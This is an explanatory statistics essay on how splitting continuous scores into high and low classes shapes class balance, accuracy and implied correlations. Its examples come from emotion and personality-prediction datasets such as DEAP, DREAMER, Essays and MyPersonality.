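A short formula gives the size of the effect for a roughly normal (bell-shaped) score centred on a scale point. Let s be the standard deviation, measured in steps of the scale. The height of a normal curve at its centre is about 0.4/s, and the tied cases occupy a strip one step wide, so about 0.4/s of all cases are tied. Equal classes would need half of the tied cases on each side of the cut. Because they all go to one side, the larger class exceeds one half by half of the tied share:

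Share of the larger class ≈ 0.5 + 0.2/s

The table gives the values from the normal curve itself, which differ slightly from the formula when s is small.

| Standard deviation in scale steps (s) | Share of cases on the median | Share of the larger class |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 69% |
| 2 | 20% | 60% |
| 4 | 10% | 55% |
| 10 | 4% | 52% |

In the example, s is 1.28, so the formula predicts that 31% of people are tied and the larger class holds 66%. The actual figures are 32% and either 64% or 68%.

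The split can be worse if the centre of the scores lies halfway between two scale points. With s = 2 and a centre of 3.5, about half of the people score 3 or less and half score 4 or more, so whether the median is 3 or 4 depends on small chance differences in the sample. Calling everyone above the median "high" gives nearly equal classes if the median is 3, but makes only 31% of people high if it is 4.

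A researcher can limit the imbalance by putting all the cases tied at the median in whichever class makes the split more even. The larger class then holds at most 50% plus half of the tied share, because the share at or above the median is at least one half, the share above it is at most one half, and the two differ by the tied share. Assigning tied cases to classes at random would make the classes equal, but people with identical scores would then have different labels, which no model could predict from the score.

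### Skewed scores cut at the mean

Skewness measures how lopsided a distribution is. It is the average cubed distance from the mean, with distances measured in standard deviations, and it is positive when the long tail is on the high side. A few very high scores pull the mean above the median, so fewer than half of the cases usually lie above the mean. For mild skewness:

Share above the mean ≈ 0.5 − 0.0665 × skewness

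The number 0.0665 is the height of the standard normal curve at its centre, 0.399, divided by 6. It comes from the first term that statisticians add to the normal curve to allow for skewness. About 46.7% of cases lie above the mean when the skewness is 0.5, and about 43.3% when it is 1. Negative skewness puts more than half of cases above the mean, for example when most customers give high ratings and a few give very low ones.

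The share of scores above the mean is known exactly for some distributions. The exponential distribution, a common model for waiting times, has a skewness of 2. The share above its mean is 1/e, or 36.8%, and the approximation gives 36.7%. Always predicting "below average" for such a score is therefore right 63.2% of the time.

The approximation fails when the skewness is large. For example, a lognormal score is one whose logarithm is normally distributed. If the logarithm has a standard deviation of 1, the score's mean lies half a standard deviation above its median on the logarithmic scale, so 30.9% of cases are above the mean. The score's skewness is about 6.2, for which the approximation gives only 9%.

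A median split avoids this problem for a finely measured score, because half of the cases lie above the median whatever the shape of the distribution. With skewed counts, however, ties at the median can make the classes unequal or even leave one empty. If 60 of 100 patients report no symptoms, the median number of symptoms is 0. The "high" class then contains 40 patients if it includes only those above the median, and all 100 if it also includes those at the median.

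### Cutting at the midpoint of the answer scale

Other researchers cut at the middle of the answer scale, for example at 5 on a scale from 1 to 9. That gives the label a meaning that does not depend on the sample, since "high" then means that a person chose an answer on the upper half of the scale. But nothing makes people's average answer fall at the midpoint. For a roughly normal score, the imbalance depends on the distance between the two:

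| Distance of the average from the midpoint | Larger class | Smaller class |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 standard deviations | 60% | 40% |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 69% | 31% |
| 1 standard deviation | 84% | 16% |

Classes can be unequal even when the stimuli are balanced. For the emotion dataset DEAP, the creators chose 40 music videos from a larger set that volunteers had rated online, taking ten for each combination of high or low valence and high or low arousal. The 32 participants in the main experiment then rated their own feelings, and the creators split the ratings at the middle of the scale. On average, 57% of a participant's valence ratings, 59% of their arousal ratings and 67% of their ratings of how much they liked the video were high.

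The creators warned about this imbalance and reported three baselines beside their results. The following table compares them with the classifier that used brain signals:

| | Arousal | Valence | Liking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of always naming the participant's larger class | 64.4% | 58.6% | 67.0% |
| Accuracy of guessing in proportion to the participant's classes | 56.2% | 52.5% | 58.6% |
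| Accuracy of a coin toss | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Accuracy of the classifier | 62.0% | 57.6% | 55.4% |
| Macro-F1 of the classifier | 0.583 | 0.563 | 0.502 |

For all three ratings, the classifier was more accurate than a coin toss but less accurate than always predicting the majority class. Its macro-F1 for arousal and valence was clearly above 0.5, the highest score a no-skill rule can reach, so the brain signals carried some information about those two ratings. For liking, the difference from 0.5 was not statistically significant.

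In DEAP, the majority baseline for arousal is 64.4%, although only 59% of the ratings are high. The baseline is higher because each classifier was trained and tested on a single participant, and participants used the scale differently. Suppose one person rates 80% of the videos high and another rates 40% high. Together, 60% of their ratings are high, but always predicting each person's larger class is right 80% of the time for the first and 60% for the second, an average of 70%. The share of high arousal ratings in DEAP had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across participants. The class balance of a whole dataset can therefore understate the majority baseline when researchers evaluate each person separately.

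In an extreme case, a midpoint cut can leave one person with a single class. *Affective Brain-Computer Interfaces* collected ratings of pictures on a scale from 1 to 5 and counted 3 or more as high. One participant never rated arousal below 3, so the paper moved the cut to 4 for that person alone. "High arousal" therefore had a stricter meaning for this participant than for the others.

Ties are also a problem when the cut is at the scale's midpoint. In the emotion dataset DREAMER, 23 people rated their feelings about 18 film clips in whole numbers from 1 to 5. A midpoint cut has to count every 3 as either high or low, and researchers disagree about which. *Explaining Deep EEG Emotion Classifiers with Central Counterfactuals* and *MONSTER* (2025), a collection of datasets for testing methods that classify time series, both count a 3 as high. *PhysioSync* (2025), a study of emotion recognition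 from several body signals, counts a 3 as low in DREAMER but counts a midpoint rating as high in DEAP.

The choice changes which class is larger for both valence and arousal. The shares for the second rule below come from DREAMER, which placed the cut in the middle and found more low ratings than high ones, so the ties must have gone to the low class.

| Rule for a rating of 3 | High valence | High arousal | Majority baseline, valence | Majority baseline, arousal |
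|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as high | 61.1% | 72.5% | 61.1% | 72.5% |
| Counts as low | 39% | 44% | 61% | 56% |

The differences between the rows imply that about 22% of the valence ratings and 28% of the arousal ratings were exactly 3. For valence, the majority baseline is almost the same under both rules, but the larger class changes from "high" to "low". A model that always predicts "high" is therefore right 61% of the time under the first rule and 39% under the second. For arousal, the majority baseline changes by more than 16 points.

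F1 also depends on which class a score of 3 falls in. Labelling every clip "high arousal" gives an F1 of 0.84 if 3 counts as high and 0.61 if it counts as low.

A third option is to leave out the ties. *Privacy-Preserving ECG-HRV Emotion Classification for Mood Swing Detection using Federated Learning* (2026), which predicts emotion from heartbeats, excludes as ambiguous any clip rated exactly at the midpoint for either valence or arousal. In DREAMER, dropping the 3s for valence would leave almost equal classes, because about 39% of the ratings lie on each side. Dropping the 3s for arousal would still leave about 62% of the remaining ratings high, since the average rating is above the midpoint. Excluding ties also removes more than a fifth of the data and makes the task easier, because the removed cases are the borderline ones.

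Ties should matter less in DEAP, because its participants could click anywhere along the scale, including between the numbers. Papers using DEAP disagree mainly about where to cut. *Evaluation in EEG Emotion Recognition* found seven definitions of the cut in the papers it reviewed. More than 30 publications counted ratings up to 5 as low, and more than 10 counted only ratings up to 4 as low. Some gave a cutoff without stating which class a rating equal to it belonged to.

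Some of these studies cut at 4.5, which is half of 9, but the midpoint of a scale from 1 to 9 is 5. If ratings are whole numbers, none fall exactly on the cut, but every 5 counts as high, so all the middle answers still end up in one class.

### A median from another sample

A median divides in half only the sample it comes from. Researchers may take it from a large reference sample, an earlier study or the training data, and then apply it to other people. If the new group scores half a standard deviation higher on average, and its scores are roughly normal with the same spread, 69% of its members lie above the old median.

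The classes can be unequal even when both samples come from the same population. If the cut is the median of m people and the new sample has n people, the share of the new sample above the cut has a standard deviation of about

0.5 × √(1/m + 1/n)

Splitting 50 test cases at the median of 200 training cases gives the share of test cases in each class a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points, so it would not be unusual for one class to hold 58% of them. With thousands of cases in both samples, this chance imbalance almost disappears, but any imbalance caused by a real difference between the two groups remains.

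Personality research has examples of classes close to 50/50 and of classes far from it. Much of this research predicts the Big Five, five traits that psychologists use to describe personality, from what people write. *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on three such datasets and published the class counts. Essays contains thoughts that students wrote down as they came, MyPersonality contains Facebook status updates, and Pandora contains Reddit posts. The first number in each cell is the count of texts labelled as showing the trait, and the percentage is the majority baseline.

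| Trait | Essays | MyPersonality | Pandora |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 1,271 / 1,196 (51.5%) | 176 / 74 (70.4%) | 6,421 / 7,800 (54.8%) |
| Conscientiousness | 1,253 / 1,214 (50.8%) | 130 / 120 (52.0%) | 2,512 / 11,709 (82.3%) |
| Extraversion | 1,276 / 1,191 (51.7%) | 96 / 154 (61.6%) | 2,902 / 11,319 (79.6%) |
| Agreeableness | 1,310 / 1,157 (53.1%) | 134 / 116 (53.6%) | 2,667 / 11,554 (81.2%) |
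| Neuroticism | 1,233 / 1,234 (50.0%) | 99 / 151 (60.4%) | 5,334 / 8,887 (62.5%) |

The labels for Essays and MyPersonality come from a shared task, in which several teams work on the same data. Its organisers, Celli, Pianesi and colleagues, write in *Workshop on Computational Personality Recognition* (2013) that they created both sets of classes with a median split.

The counts for Essays fit that description. Agreeableness has the least equal classes, with 1,310 of 2,467 writers in the high class. A median split can produce that count if at least 77 writers, about 3%, have exactly the median score.

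The counts for MyPersonality are harder to explain. At most 125 of the 250 users can score above the group's own median, so the high class for openness could have 176 users only if at least 51 shared the median score. The questionnaire had 100 questions. If each trait had 20, with answers from 1 to 5, its total score could take 81 values. If the standard deviation was 12 points, only about 8 users (3%) would be tied at the median.

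Iacobelli and Culotta (2013), who took part in the shared task, write in *Too Neurotic, Not Too Friendly*, however, that the classes in MyPersonality came from the average scores. A cut at the mean of these 250 users would not easily explain the openness counts either. For 70% of users to lie above the mean, the scores would need a very long tail on the low side. But Di Cursi and colleagues describe the scores as heavily right-skewed, which usually means a long tail on the high side and fewer than half of the users above the mean.

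Most likely, the cutoff was calculated from a different group. Celli and colleagues state that the 250 users are a subset of the larger myPersonality sample, chosen because both personality and social network data were available for them. They do not state which group they used to calculate the median. If they used the larger sample, and the scores were roughly normal, the counts could be explained by the 250 users scoring, on average, only about half a standard deviation higher on openness and about 0.3 standard deviations lower on extraversion than the larger sample. Chance alone would not produce such counts, because the share of 250 randomly chosen people above the larger sample's median would have a standard deviation of only about 3 percentage points.

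Whatever its cause, the imbalance was large enough that always naming the larger class beat all five methods Iacobelli and Culotta tested on MyPersonality for openness, extraversion, neuroticism and agreeableness. For openness, this baseline reached 70.4%, compared with 66.0% for the best method. Conscientiousness, where the baseline was 52.0%, was the only trait on which any method did better.

### A deliberately high cut

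The large imbalances in Pandora are intentional. Pandora gives scores as whole numbers from 1 to 100, so Di Cursi and colleagues had to create the classes themselves. They converted the scores to MyPersonality's 1-to-5 scale. For each trait, they set the cut at the highest MyPersonality score labeled "trait absent" and counted only texts by people who scored above it as showing the trait.

Di Cursi and colleagues chose this rule over a mean or median split so that the positive class would contain strong cases. In their view, many people labelled negative in MyPersonality do show the trait, but weakly, because the cut there lies at the peak of the distribution. They accepted unequal classes to get a clearer positive class.

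The same rule produced very different class balances for the five traits. About 45% of the Pandora texts are positive for openness and 18% for conscientiousness. Always answering "absent" is therefore right about 55% of the time for openness and 82% for conscientiousness, and an average accuracy over the five traits would combine baselines that differ by up to 27 points.

The counts are also of texts rather than people. Pandora has 14,221 texts by 1,608 users, so users who wrote more texts affect the class balance more. Splitting the users exactly at their median score could still leave unequal numbers of texts in the two classes, if users with high scores wrote more or fewer texts than users with low scores.

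### When the shift is small

Cutting a finely graded, roughly symmetric score at the sample's own median or mean leaves the classes almost equal. Shorter questionnaires have fewer possible scores, which can make the classes much less equal. The BFI-2, a questionnaire for the Big Five, has 12 questions for each trait, while the short BFI-10 has two. If people answer each question from 1 to 5, the sum for a trait can take 49 values on the long form and 9 on the short one. If the standard deviation is a fifth of the range on both forms and the centre falls on a possible score, the larger class holds about 52% of people on the long form and 62% on the short one.

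*Inferred vs traditional personality assessment* (Novikov, Mararitsa and Nozdrachev, 2021) claims that any split near the middle of a bell-shaped, discrete score makes one class larger by a non-negligible amount. This holds for single ratings and short scales, but the two neuroticism classes in the Essays dataset differ by only one person.

Even a slight class imbalance can matter when the reported gains are small. In Essays, the majority baseline for agreeableness is 53.1%, so an accuracy of 55% is 5 points above a coin toss but only about 2 points above that baseline. Iacobelli and Culotta's best accuracy for this trait was 54.8%.

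Readers can allow for any of these shifts if they know the class counts, but many papers leave them out. Of about 170 articles that had analysed DEAP by March 2020, *Affective Brain-Computer Interfaces* found only about 33 that mentioned or took account of class imbalance. Readers can't reliably infer the counts from the term "median split", because Celli and colleagues use it both for the 50/50 classes of neuroticism in Essays and for the 70/30 classes of openness in MyPersonality.

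## How strong a prediction does an accuracy at a median split stand for?

An accuracy of 67% on two equal classes means that one case in three is misclassified. If researchers made the classes by splitting a bell-shaped score at its median, the prediction may have a correlation of 0.5 with the score. The correlation, r, measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, from 0 for no linear relation to 1 for a perfect one (or −1 if the line slopes down). The accuracy looks low for that correlation because most cases lie near the median, where a small error in the prediction can put a case in the wrong class.

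### Errors near the cut

Suppose that a model predicts a numerical score and that the predictions and the scores are jointly normal. This means that both are bell-shaped, that they are related along a straight line, and that the scatter around the line is the same everywhere. Suppose also that the label cut and the prediction cut are both at the median. The chance that the model puts a person in the right class then depends on how far that person's score is from the median:

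| Distance of the score from the median | Share of people at least this far away | Chance of the right class, r = 0.5 | Chance of the right class, r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 standard deviations | 92% | 52% | 58% |
| 0.25 standard deviations | 80% | 56% | 70% |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 62% | 61% | 85% |
| 1 standard deviation | 32% | 72% | 98% |
| 2 standard deviations | 5% | 88% | over 99% |

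About 38% of people are within half a standard deviation of the median. For them, the model with r = 0.5 does only a little better than a coin toss, and even the model with r = 0.9 makes many mistakes. Two people just above and just below the median are almost alike, but putting one of them in the wrong class lowers accuracy as much as putting the highest scorer in the low class.

### The arcsine formula

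Averaged over everyone, the chance of the right class comes to:

Accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

Here π is the circle constant, 3.14159, not the prevalence, and the arcsine is in radians. Meyer (2009), in *The Bivariate Normal Copula*, traces the result to Stieltjes in 1889.

A geometrical argument shows where it comes from. Rescale the prediction X and the score Y so that both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The score is then the sum of a part that follows the prediction and an independent normal error Z:

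Y = rX + √(1 − r²) × Z

Each case is a point on a graph with X on the horizontal axis and Z on the vertical axis. Because X and Z are independent and normal with the same spread, a point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the centre. Cases with a prediction above the median lie to the right of a vertical line through the centre. Cases with a score above the median lie on one side of a second line through the centre, tilted from the first by an angle whose cosine is r.

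Prediction and score disagree only in the two opposite wedges between these lines. Each wedge has an angle of arccos(r) out of a full circle of 2π, so together they hold a share arccos(r)/π of the cases. The accuracy is the remaining share, 1 − arccos(r)/π, which equals 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. At r = 0.5, each wedge has an angle of 60 degrees. Together they cover 120 of 360 degrees, so the model is wrong on one third of the cases and right on two thirds.

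| Correlation (r) | Accuracy at a median split | Variance explained (r²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 56% | 4% |
| 0.3 | 60% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 25% |
| 0.7 | 75% | 49% |
| 0.9 | 86% | 81% |

For weak predictions, every 0.1 of correlation adds about 3 percentage points of accuracy. Accuracy rises much faster near a correlation of 1. A correlation of 0.99 gives 95.5% accuracy, so the last 0.01 adds more than 4 points.

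The formula for accuracy at a median split also applies to pairs of people. Dunlap (1994), in *Generalizing the Common Language Effect Size Indicator to Bivariate Normal Correlations*, converted r into the probability that, of two randomly chosen people, the one higher on the first variable is also higher on the second. The formula is the same because the differences between two people on the two variables are also jointly normal, with the same correlation and a median of zero. East Carolina University's *CL*, a teaching handout on this measure, repeats Dunlap's example of the heights of fathers and sons, which had a correlation of 0.40. At that correlation, the taller of two fathers has a 63% chance of having the taller son, and a father who is taller than average has the same chance of having a son who is taller than average.

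### From accuracy back to correlation

Solving the formula for r gives the inverse:

r = sin(π × (accuracy − 1/2))

| Accuracy at a median split | Implied correlation |
|---|---|
| 55% | 0.16 |
| 60% | 0.31 |
| 65% | 0.45 |
| 70% | 0.59 |
| 75% | 0.71 |
| 80% | 0.81 |
| 90% | 0.95 |

The inverse is valid only if the true classes are equal in size and the scores are jointly normal. Even then, it underestimates the correlation if the model's cutoff is not at the median of its own output. For example, a model with r = 0.5 that labels only 30% of people "high", when half of them are, has an accuracy of 64.3%, which the inverse converts to a correlation of 0.43. Under these assumptions, the implied correlation is therefore a lower bound on the correlation of the underlying predictions, apart from sampling error.

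When accuracy is near 50%, small class imbalances greatly affect the correlation it converts to. Iacobelli and Culotta's 54.8% accuracy for agreeableness in Essays converts to a correlation of 0.15. Always guessing the larger class gives 53.1%, which converts to 0.10 even though a constant guess is unrelated to the scores.

### One predictor at two class balances

The problem grows when the classes are clearly unequal. If researchers call the top 30% of scores "high" and the other 70% "low", the earlier predictor with r = 0.5 ranks people exactly as well as it did with a median split.

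The accuracy now depends on where the predictions are cut. One natural choice is to label the top 30% of predictions "high", so that both cuts are at the 70th percentile. The arcsine formula no longer applies, but a more general result in Meyer gives the share of people above both cuts. It is the product of the shares above each cut, plus the integral of the joint normal density at the point where the cuts cross, taken over correlations from 0 to r. The product is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, the share of people a guesser would correctly label "high" by luck. At r = 0.5 the integral adds 0.067, so 15.7% of people are above both cuts.

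The predictor therefore identifies 52% of the people who are actually in the high class. Out of 1,000 people, it correctly labels 157 high and 557 low, an accuracy of 71.4%. That is nearly five points higher than at the median split, but the majority baseline rises from 50% to 70%, so the margin over the baseline shrinks from 16.7 points to 1.4.

A stricter prediction cut gives a higher accuracy, because predicting "high" rather than "low" improves expected accuracy only for people who are more likely than not to be high. A person whose prediction is x standard deviations above the mean has an expected score r × x standard deviations above the mean. The label cut is 0.524 standard deviations above the mean, so at r = 0.5 a person is more likely high than low only if x exceeds 1.049, which is true of only 14.7% of people.

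| Out of 1,000 people, 300 of them high | Both cuts at the 70th percentile | Accuracy-maximising prediction cut |
|---|---|---|
| High and labelled high | 157 | 90 |
| High but labelled low | 143 | 210 |
| Low but labelled high | 143 | 57 |
| Low and labelled low | 557 | 643 |
| Accuracy | 71.4% | 73.3% |
| Margin over always answering "low" | 1.4 points | 3.3 points |

The stricter cut is two points more accurate, but it misses 70% of the people in the high class, so it would be worse for a researcher who wants to find them.

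The same calculation for other class balances, still with r = 0.5, shows how little of the predictor's strength remains visible in its accuracy:

| Class balance | Majority baseline | Accuracy, same percentile | Margin | Accuracy, best cut | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 50% | 66.7% | +16.7 | 66.7% | +16.7 |
| 60/40 | 60% | 67.8% | +7.8 | 68.4% | +8.4 |
| 70/30 | 70% | 71.4% | +1.4 | 73.3% | +3.3 |
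| 80/20 | 80% | 77.4% | −2.6 | 80.8% | +0.8 |
| 90/10 | 90% | 86.5% | −3.5 | 90.1% | +0.1 |

From the top row to the bottom, accuracy rises by 20 points or more while the margin almost disappears or turns negative. With the best prediction cut, the margin never falls below zero, because a cut high enough to label everyone "low" gives a margin of zero. At 90/10, the best cut is nearly that high and labels only about 5 people in 1,000 "high".

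Neither the accuracy nor its margin over the majority baseline is enough on its own to identify the strength of the prediction. A reader who saw 71.4% or 73.3% and assumed a median split would infer a correlation of 0.62 or 0.67 instead of 0.5. Under the same assumption, always answering "low" would look like a correlation of 0.59. A margin of 1.4 points makes the prediction look weaker than it is, with almost no skill, because when both cuts are at the 70th percentile, a predictor needs a correlation of about 0.455 just to match the majority baseline.

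The full confusion matrix solves this problem if the scores are jointly normal. If 300 of 1,000 cases are truly high, 300 are labelled high and 157 are both, r can only be 0.5. Statisticians call this estimate the tetrachoric correlation. Reviewers who convert published performance figures into correlations, as Novikov and colleagues did for personality prediction, often lack these counts.

### Noisy labels limit the accuracy

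The calculations so far have treated the score that defines the classes as free of measurement error. But a person who answers the same questionnaire again a few weeks later usually gets a somewhat different score, so people near the median can change class even if nothing about them has changed.

The retest correlation, which is the correlation between the same people's scores on two occasions, measures how repeatable the scores are. Novikov and colleagues cite estimates between 0.674 and 0.851 for Big Five questionnaires taken several weeks apart, depending on the trait and the questionnaire. For correlations in this range, the arcsine formula gives between 73.5% and 82.4% of people falling in the same half both times. So if researchers used a questionnaire to predict its own median-split labels a few weeks later, they would be wrong about roughly one person in four to one in six.

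Most people who change class on a retest first scored near the median. With a retest correlation of 0.75, someone who scored a tenth of a standard deviation above the median has a 55% chance of scoring above it again. The chance is 87% for someone who scored one standard deviation above it.

A model could predict a score better than a retest does if its predictions matched the true trait, the part of the score that stays the same from one occasion to the next. Under the usual assumptions of test theory, each score is the true trait plus a random error, and the retest correlation, R, is the share of the variance in the scores that comes from the true trait. The correlation between the true trait and a single score is then √R, which is higher than R because only the score contains error.

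| Retest correlation (R) | Same class on a second test | Correlation of true trait with one score (√R) | Accuracy of a perfect predictor of the true trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.674 | 73.5% | 0.821 | 80.7% |
| 0.851 | 82.4% | 0.923 | 87.4% |

Even perfect knowledge of the trait would therefore give an accuracy of only about 81% to 87% on these labels. *Measurement error in "big five factors" personality assessment*, a meta-analysis of 848 retest coefficients, found averages from 0.69 for agreeableness to 0.76 for extraversion. These averages narrow the range for the maximum accuracy to between 81% and 84%.

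The ceiling depends on several assumptions:

- The scores are normal, and researchers split them at the median.
- The trait does not change between the two tests. Real change lowers the retest correlation and makes the ceiling look lower than it is.
- The errors on the two occasions are independent and equally large. If people remember their earlier answers and repeat them, the retest correlation is too high, and so is the ceiling.
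- The model has no information about the error in the particular score that defines the label.

The last assumption can fail when people write a text on the same day they fill in the questionnaire. A bad mood could affect both, and a model that picks up the mood would predict part of the error as well as part of the trait. Its accuracy could then exceed the ceiling without any better prediction of the person's lasting character. An accuracy above 87% on such labels is therefore possible but needs an explanation, such as shared mood, leaked test data or unequal classes.

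Because the labels are noisy, a model may also predict the trait better than its accuracy suggests. Suppose a model's predictions correlate at 0.5 with scores on a questionnaire whose retest correlation is 0.72, the meta-analysis's average for conscientiousness. Dividing 0.5 by √0.72 gives a correlation of 0.59 with the true trait. The model would then be right about 70.1% of the time if the labels came from a median split of the true trait, compared with 66.7% on the questionnaire's labels. Nobody can observe the true trait, so the 70.1% figure depends entirely on the assumptions.

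### Leaving out the middle

Researchers sometimes respond to noisy labels by removing people near the median, so that only clear cases of "high" and "low" remain. This raises the accuracy without improving the model. At r = 0.5, with the prediction cut still at the median, accuracy is 75.9% for people in the top and bottom quarters of the score and 57.4% for those in the middle half. Leaving out the middle half raises the reported accuracy by more than nine points.

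| People kept in the test | Accuracy at r = 0.5 | Correlation a reader would infer |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 66.7% | 0.50 |
| Top and bottom thirds | 72.6% | 0.65 |
| Top and bottom quarters | 75.9% | 0.73 |
| Top and bottom tenths | 83.8% | 0.87 |

The classes stay equal in every row, so the majority baseline is always 50% and doesn't help a reader tell the rows apart. The reader can do that only if the paper reports how many people the researchers left out.

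The higher figure does not apply to new people, because nobody knows beforehand who will have a middling score. But a model can be set to give no answer when its prediction is close to the median. Because the normal distribution is symmetric in prediction and score, a model with r = 0.5 that answers only for the half of people with the most extreme predictions also reaches 75.9%. Researchers can claim this accuracy for new people, as long as they state that the model gives no answer for the other half.

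Psychologists have long studied this kind of selection as "extreme groups". Preacher, Rucker and colleagues (2005), in *Use of the Extreme Groups Approach*, found that it has one real advantage when the second variable is expensive to measure. For the same number of people measured, choosing those with extreme values on the first variable makes it easier to detect whether the two are related at all. But selection inflates standardised measures of the relationship's strength, including the correlation. At a true correlation of 0.5, keeping only the top and bottom quarters raises it to about 0.62. Preacher (2015), in *Extreme Groups Designs*, notes that the inflation is greatest for correlations near 0.5 and shrinks as the correlation approaches 0 or 1.

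The advantage disappears if researchers collect data from everyone and then delete the middle scores. Preacher calls this "post hoc subgrouping" and points out that it doesn't reduce the cost of collecting data and lowers the chance of detecting a relation, since it discards measurements. Tests of classifiers on datasets with the middle removed usually do this.

One defence of the practice is that scores in the middle are less reliable, but in Preacher and colleagues' model of a 15-question scale they were slightly more reliable. Reliability, the share of the variance that reflects true differences between people, was 0.42 in the middle half and 0.35 in each of the outer quarters. Combining the two outer quarters raised it to 0.88, above the 0.81 of the whole scale, because the combined group contains very different people, which increases the true variance. The individual measurements did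 not become more precise.

Their result is consistent with the many changes of class near the median. A middle score can be measured as precisely as any other and still be close enough to the cut for a small error to change its label. The split makes these labels unreliable, and deleting the middle scores hides the problem.

### How much information a split discards

Splitting a score also makes its relation to another variable harder to detect. Cohen (1983), in *The Cost of Dichotomization*, calculated that when two variables are jointly normal, splitting one at its mean reduces their correlation to 0.798 of its former value. This factor is √(2/π), the average distance of a standard normal score from its mean. It is also the correlation between a normal score and its "high" and "low" labels, so it limits how well the labels can represent the score.

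Squaring 0.798 gives 0.637, the share of the explained variance that remains after one variable is split. Cohen's abstract gives 0.647, but the article's derivation leads to 0.637. For the case where both variables are split, Cohen applied the factor twice and concluded that the explained variance falls to 0.405r².

The second figure is too low unless the correlation is small. Vargha, Rudas and colleagues (1996), in *Dichotomization, Partial Correlation, and Conditional Independence*, showed the mistake with a simple case. If two variables have a correlation of 1, every person is on the same side of both medians, so the two sets of labels also have a correlation of 1, but Cohen's calculation gives 0.637. With equal classes, the correlation between the labels is twice the accuracy minus one, so the arcsine formula gives its correct value as (2/π) × arcsin(r).

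| Correlation (r) | Variance explained, no split | One variable split | Both split, correct | Both split, Cohen's 0.405r² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9.0% | 5.7% | 3.8% | 3.6% |
| 0.5 | 25.0% | 15.9% | 11.1% | 10.1% |
| 0.7 | 49.0% | 31.2% | 24.4% | 19.9% |
| 0.9 | 81.0% | 51.6% | 50.8% | 32.8% |

The two calculations give nearly the same results at the modest correlations common in psychology, so Cohen's practical conclusions still hold. With a true correlation of 0.30 and 80 people, a standard significance test has a 78% chance of detecting the relation. Splitting one variable lowers the chance to 57%, the same as testing 50 people with unsplit scores. Splitting both lowers it to 39%, the same as testing 32 people with unsplit scores. Cohen estimated that one split is equivalent to discarding about 38% of the sample, and two splits to discarding 60%.

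Researchers who split a score away from its mean to isolate "clear-cut" cases lose more information than they would with a split in the middle. A single split one standard deviation from the mean keeps only 44% of the explained variance, and one at 1.5 standard deviations keeps only 27%. Cohen acknowledged that real data are never exactly normal and that the factors may be 1% to 15% higher in practice.

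Accuracy on a split score involves two splits, one of the label and one of the prediction. Researchers who have the numerical scores and predictions can calculate their correlation directly and avoid losing information to the splits. They give up that option if they train a model only to choose between "high" and "low".

### The dispute over median splits

Psychologists have argued about median splits for decades, mostly about splits of explanatory variables, such as dividing people into high and low self-esteem and comparing how they behave. *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables* (MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues, 2002) makes the best-known case against them. Its first objection is that a split separates two people who score just either side of the median, yet groups someone just above the median with someone at the very top.

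To illustrate how a median split can weaken a result, they simulated 50 cases from a population in which two variables had a correlation of 0.40. The correlation in this sample happened to be 0.30, which was statistically significant. After they split one variable at its median, the correlation was 0.21 and no longer significant. When they split both variables, 26 of the 50 cases were above both medians or below both. If those cases are counted as correct predictions, the accuracy is 52%, although the arcsine formula gives 63% for the population.

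A median split can also make a correlation look stronger by chance, especially in small samples. MacCallum and colleagues drew 10,000 samples of 50 cases from a population with a correlation of 0.30, and in 2,430 of them the correlation was larger after a median split of one variable. With 300 cases, this happened 434 times. They conclude that researchers should suspect chance when a relation gets stronger after a split. A split can also hide a curved relation, for example when people with middle scores behave differently from people at both extremes.

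Splitting two related explanatory variables at their medians can produce effects that do not exist. In another simulated dataset, the second variable had no effect once the analysis controlled for the first, but its effect was statistically significant after both were split. Splitting the first variable discarded some of its information, and the second variable supplied part of that information because the two were related.

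Iacobucci, Posavac and colleagues (2015), in *Toward a more nuanced understanding of the statistical properties of a median split*, defended median splits in consumer research. They accepted that splits reduce the chance of finding a real effect, but argued that larger samples can make up for it. They considered false effects the more serious danger, and traced them to correlation between the explanatory variables. Experimenters often assign one factor at random and split one measured trait. Random assignment leaves the two uncorrelated except by chance, so Iacobucci and colleagues considered a median split fully legitimate for this design.

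McClelland, Lynch and colleagues disputed these arguments in *Median splits, Type II errors, and false–positive consumer psychology* (2015) and reported technical errors in the simulations. Iacobucci and colleagues replied in *The median split* (2015) that splits are acceptable when the explanatory variables are uncorrelated.

The two sides have less to disagree about when those variables are correlated. In a letter that Gelman published in *Gary McClelland agrees with me that dichotomizing continuous variables is a bad idea*, McClelland considers two explanatory variables with a correlation of 0.5. He calculates that median splits reduce the correlation to 0.33 and make the estimated effect of each variable five sixths of its own effect plus one sixth of the other's. A variable with no effect would thus seem to have a sixth of the other's effect. Keeping only people in the top or bottom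 third on both variables instead raises the correlation to 0.7.

The 2015 defence of splitting at the median gives little support to accuracy figures for two classes made that way, because the variable being split is the outcome that the model predicts. Whether explanatory variables are correlated has no bearing on splitting the outcome. A larger sample would make an estimated accuracy of 66.7% more precise, but it would not remove the noise in the labels or the dependence on class balance.

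Iacobucci and colleagues offer one argument that also applies to outcomes. A physician may know that symptoms are a matter of degree and still have to decide whether they are severe enough to treat. When a decision depends on a threshold, accuracy at that threshold is useful, provided that both kinds of error are equally harmful. A sample's median is rarely such a threshold, because it depends on who is in the sample.

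## What happened when a whole field reported accuracy this way?

Researchers have trained hundreds of models to predict personality from texts, photos, phone records and other digital traces. Personality questionnaires give numerical scores, but many researchers split the scores into "high" and "low" classes and reported accuracy. In 2021, Novikov and colleagues reviewed the field and found that they could not compare the studies' results without converting them to a common measure.

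### What 218 papers reported

The review covers 218 papers, published from 2017 onwards, that built models to predict stable psychological traits. Accuracy was the most common measure, and 40 papers gave no other:

| Measure | Papers reporting it | Papers reporting nothing else |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 96 | 40 |
| F1 | 63 | 18 |
| Mean squared error or its square root | 43 | 15 |
| Correlation | 32 | 8 |
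| One minus mean absolute error | 14 | 11 |

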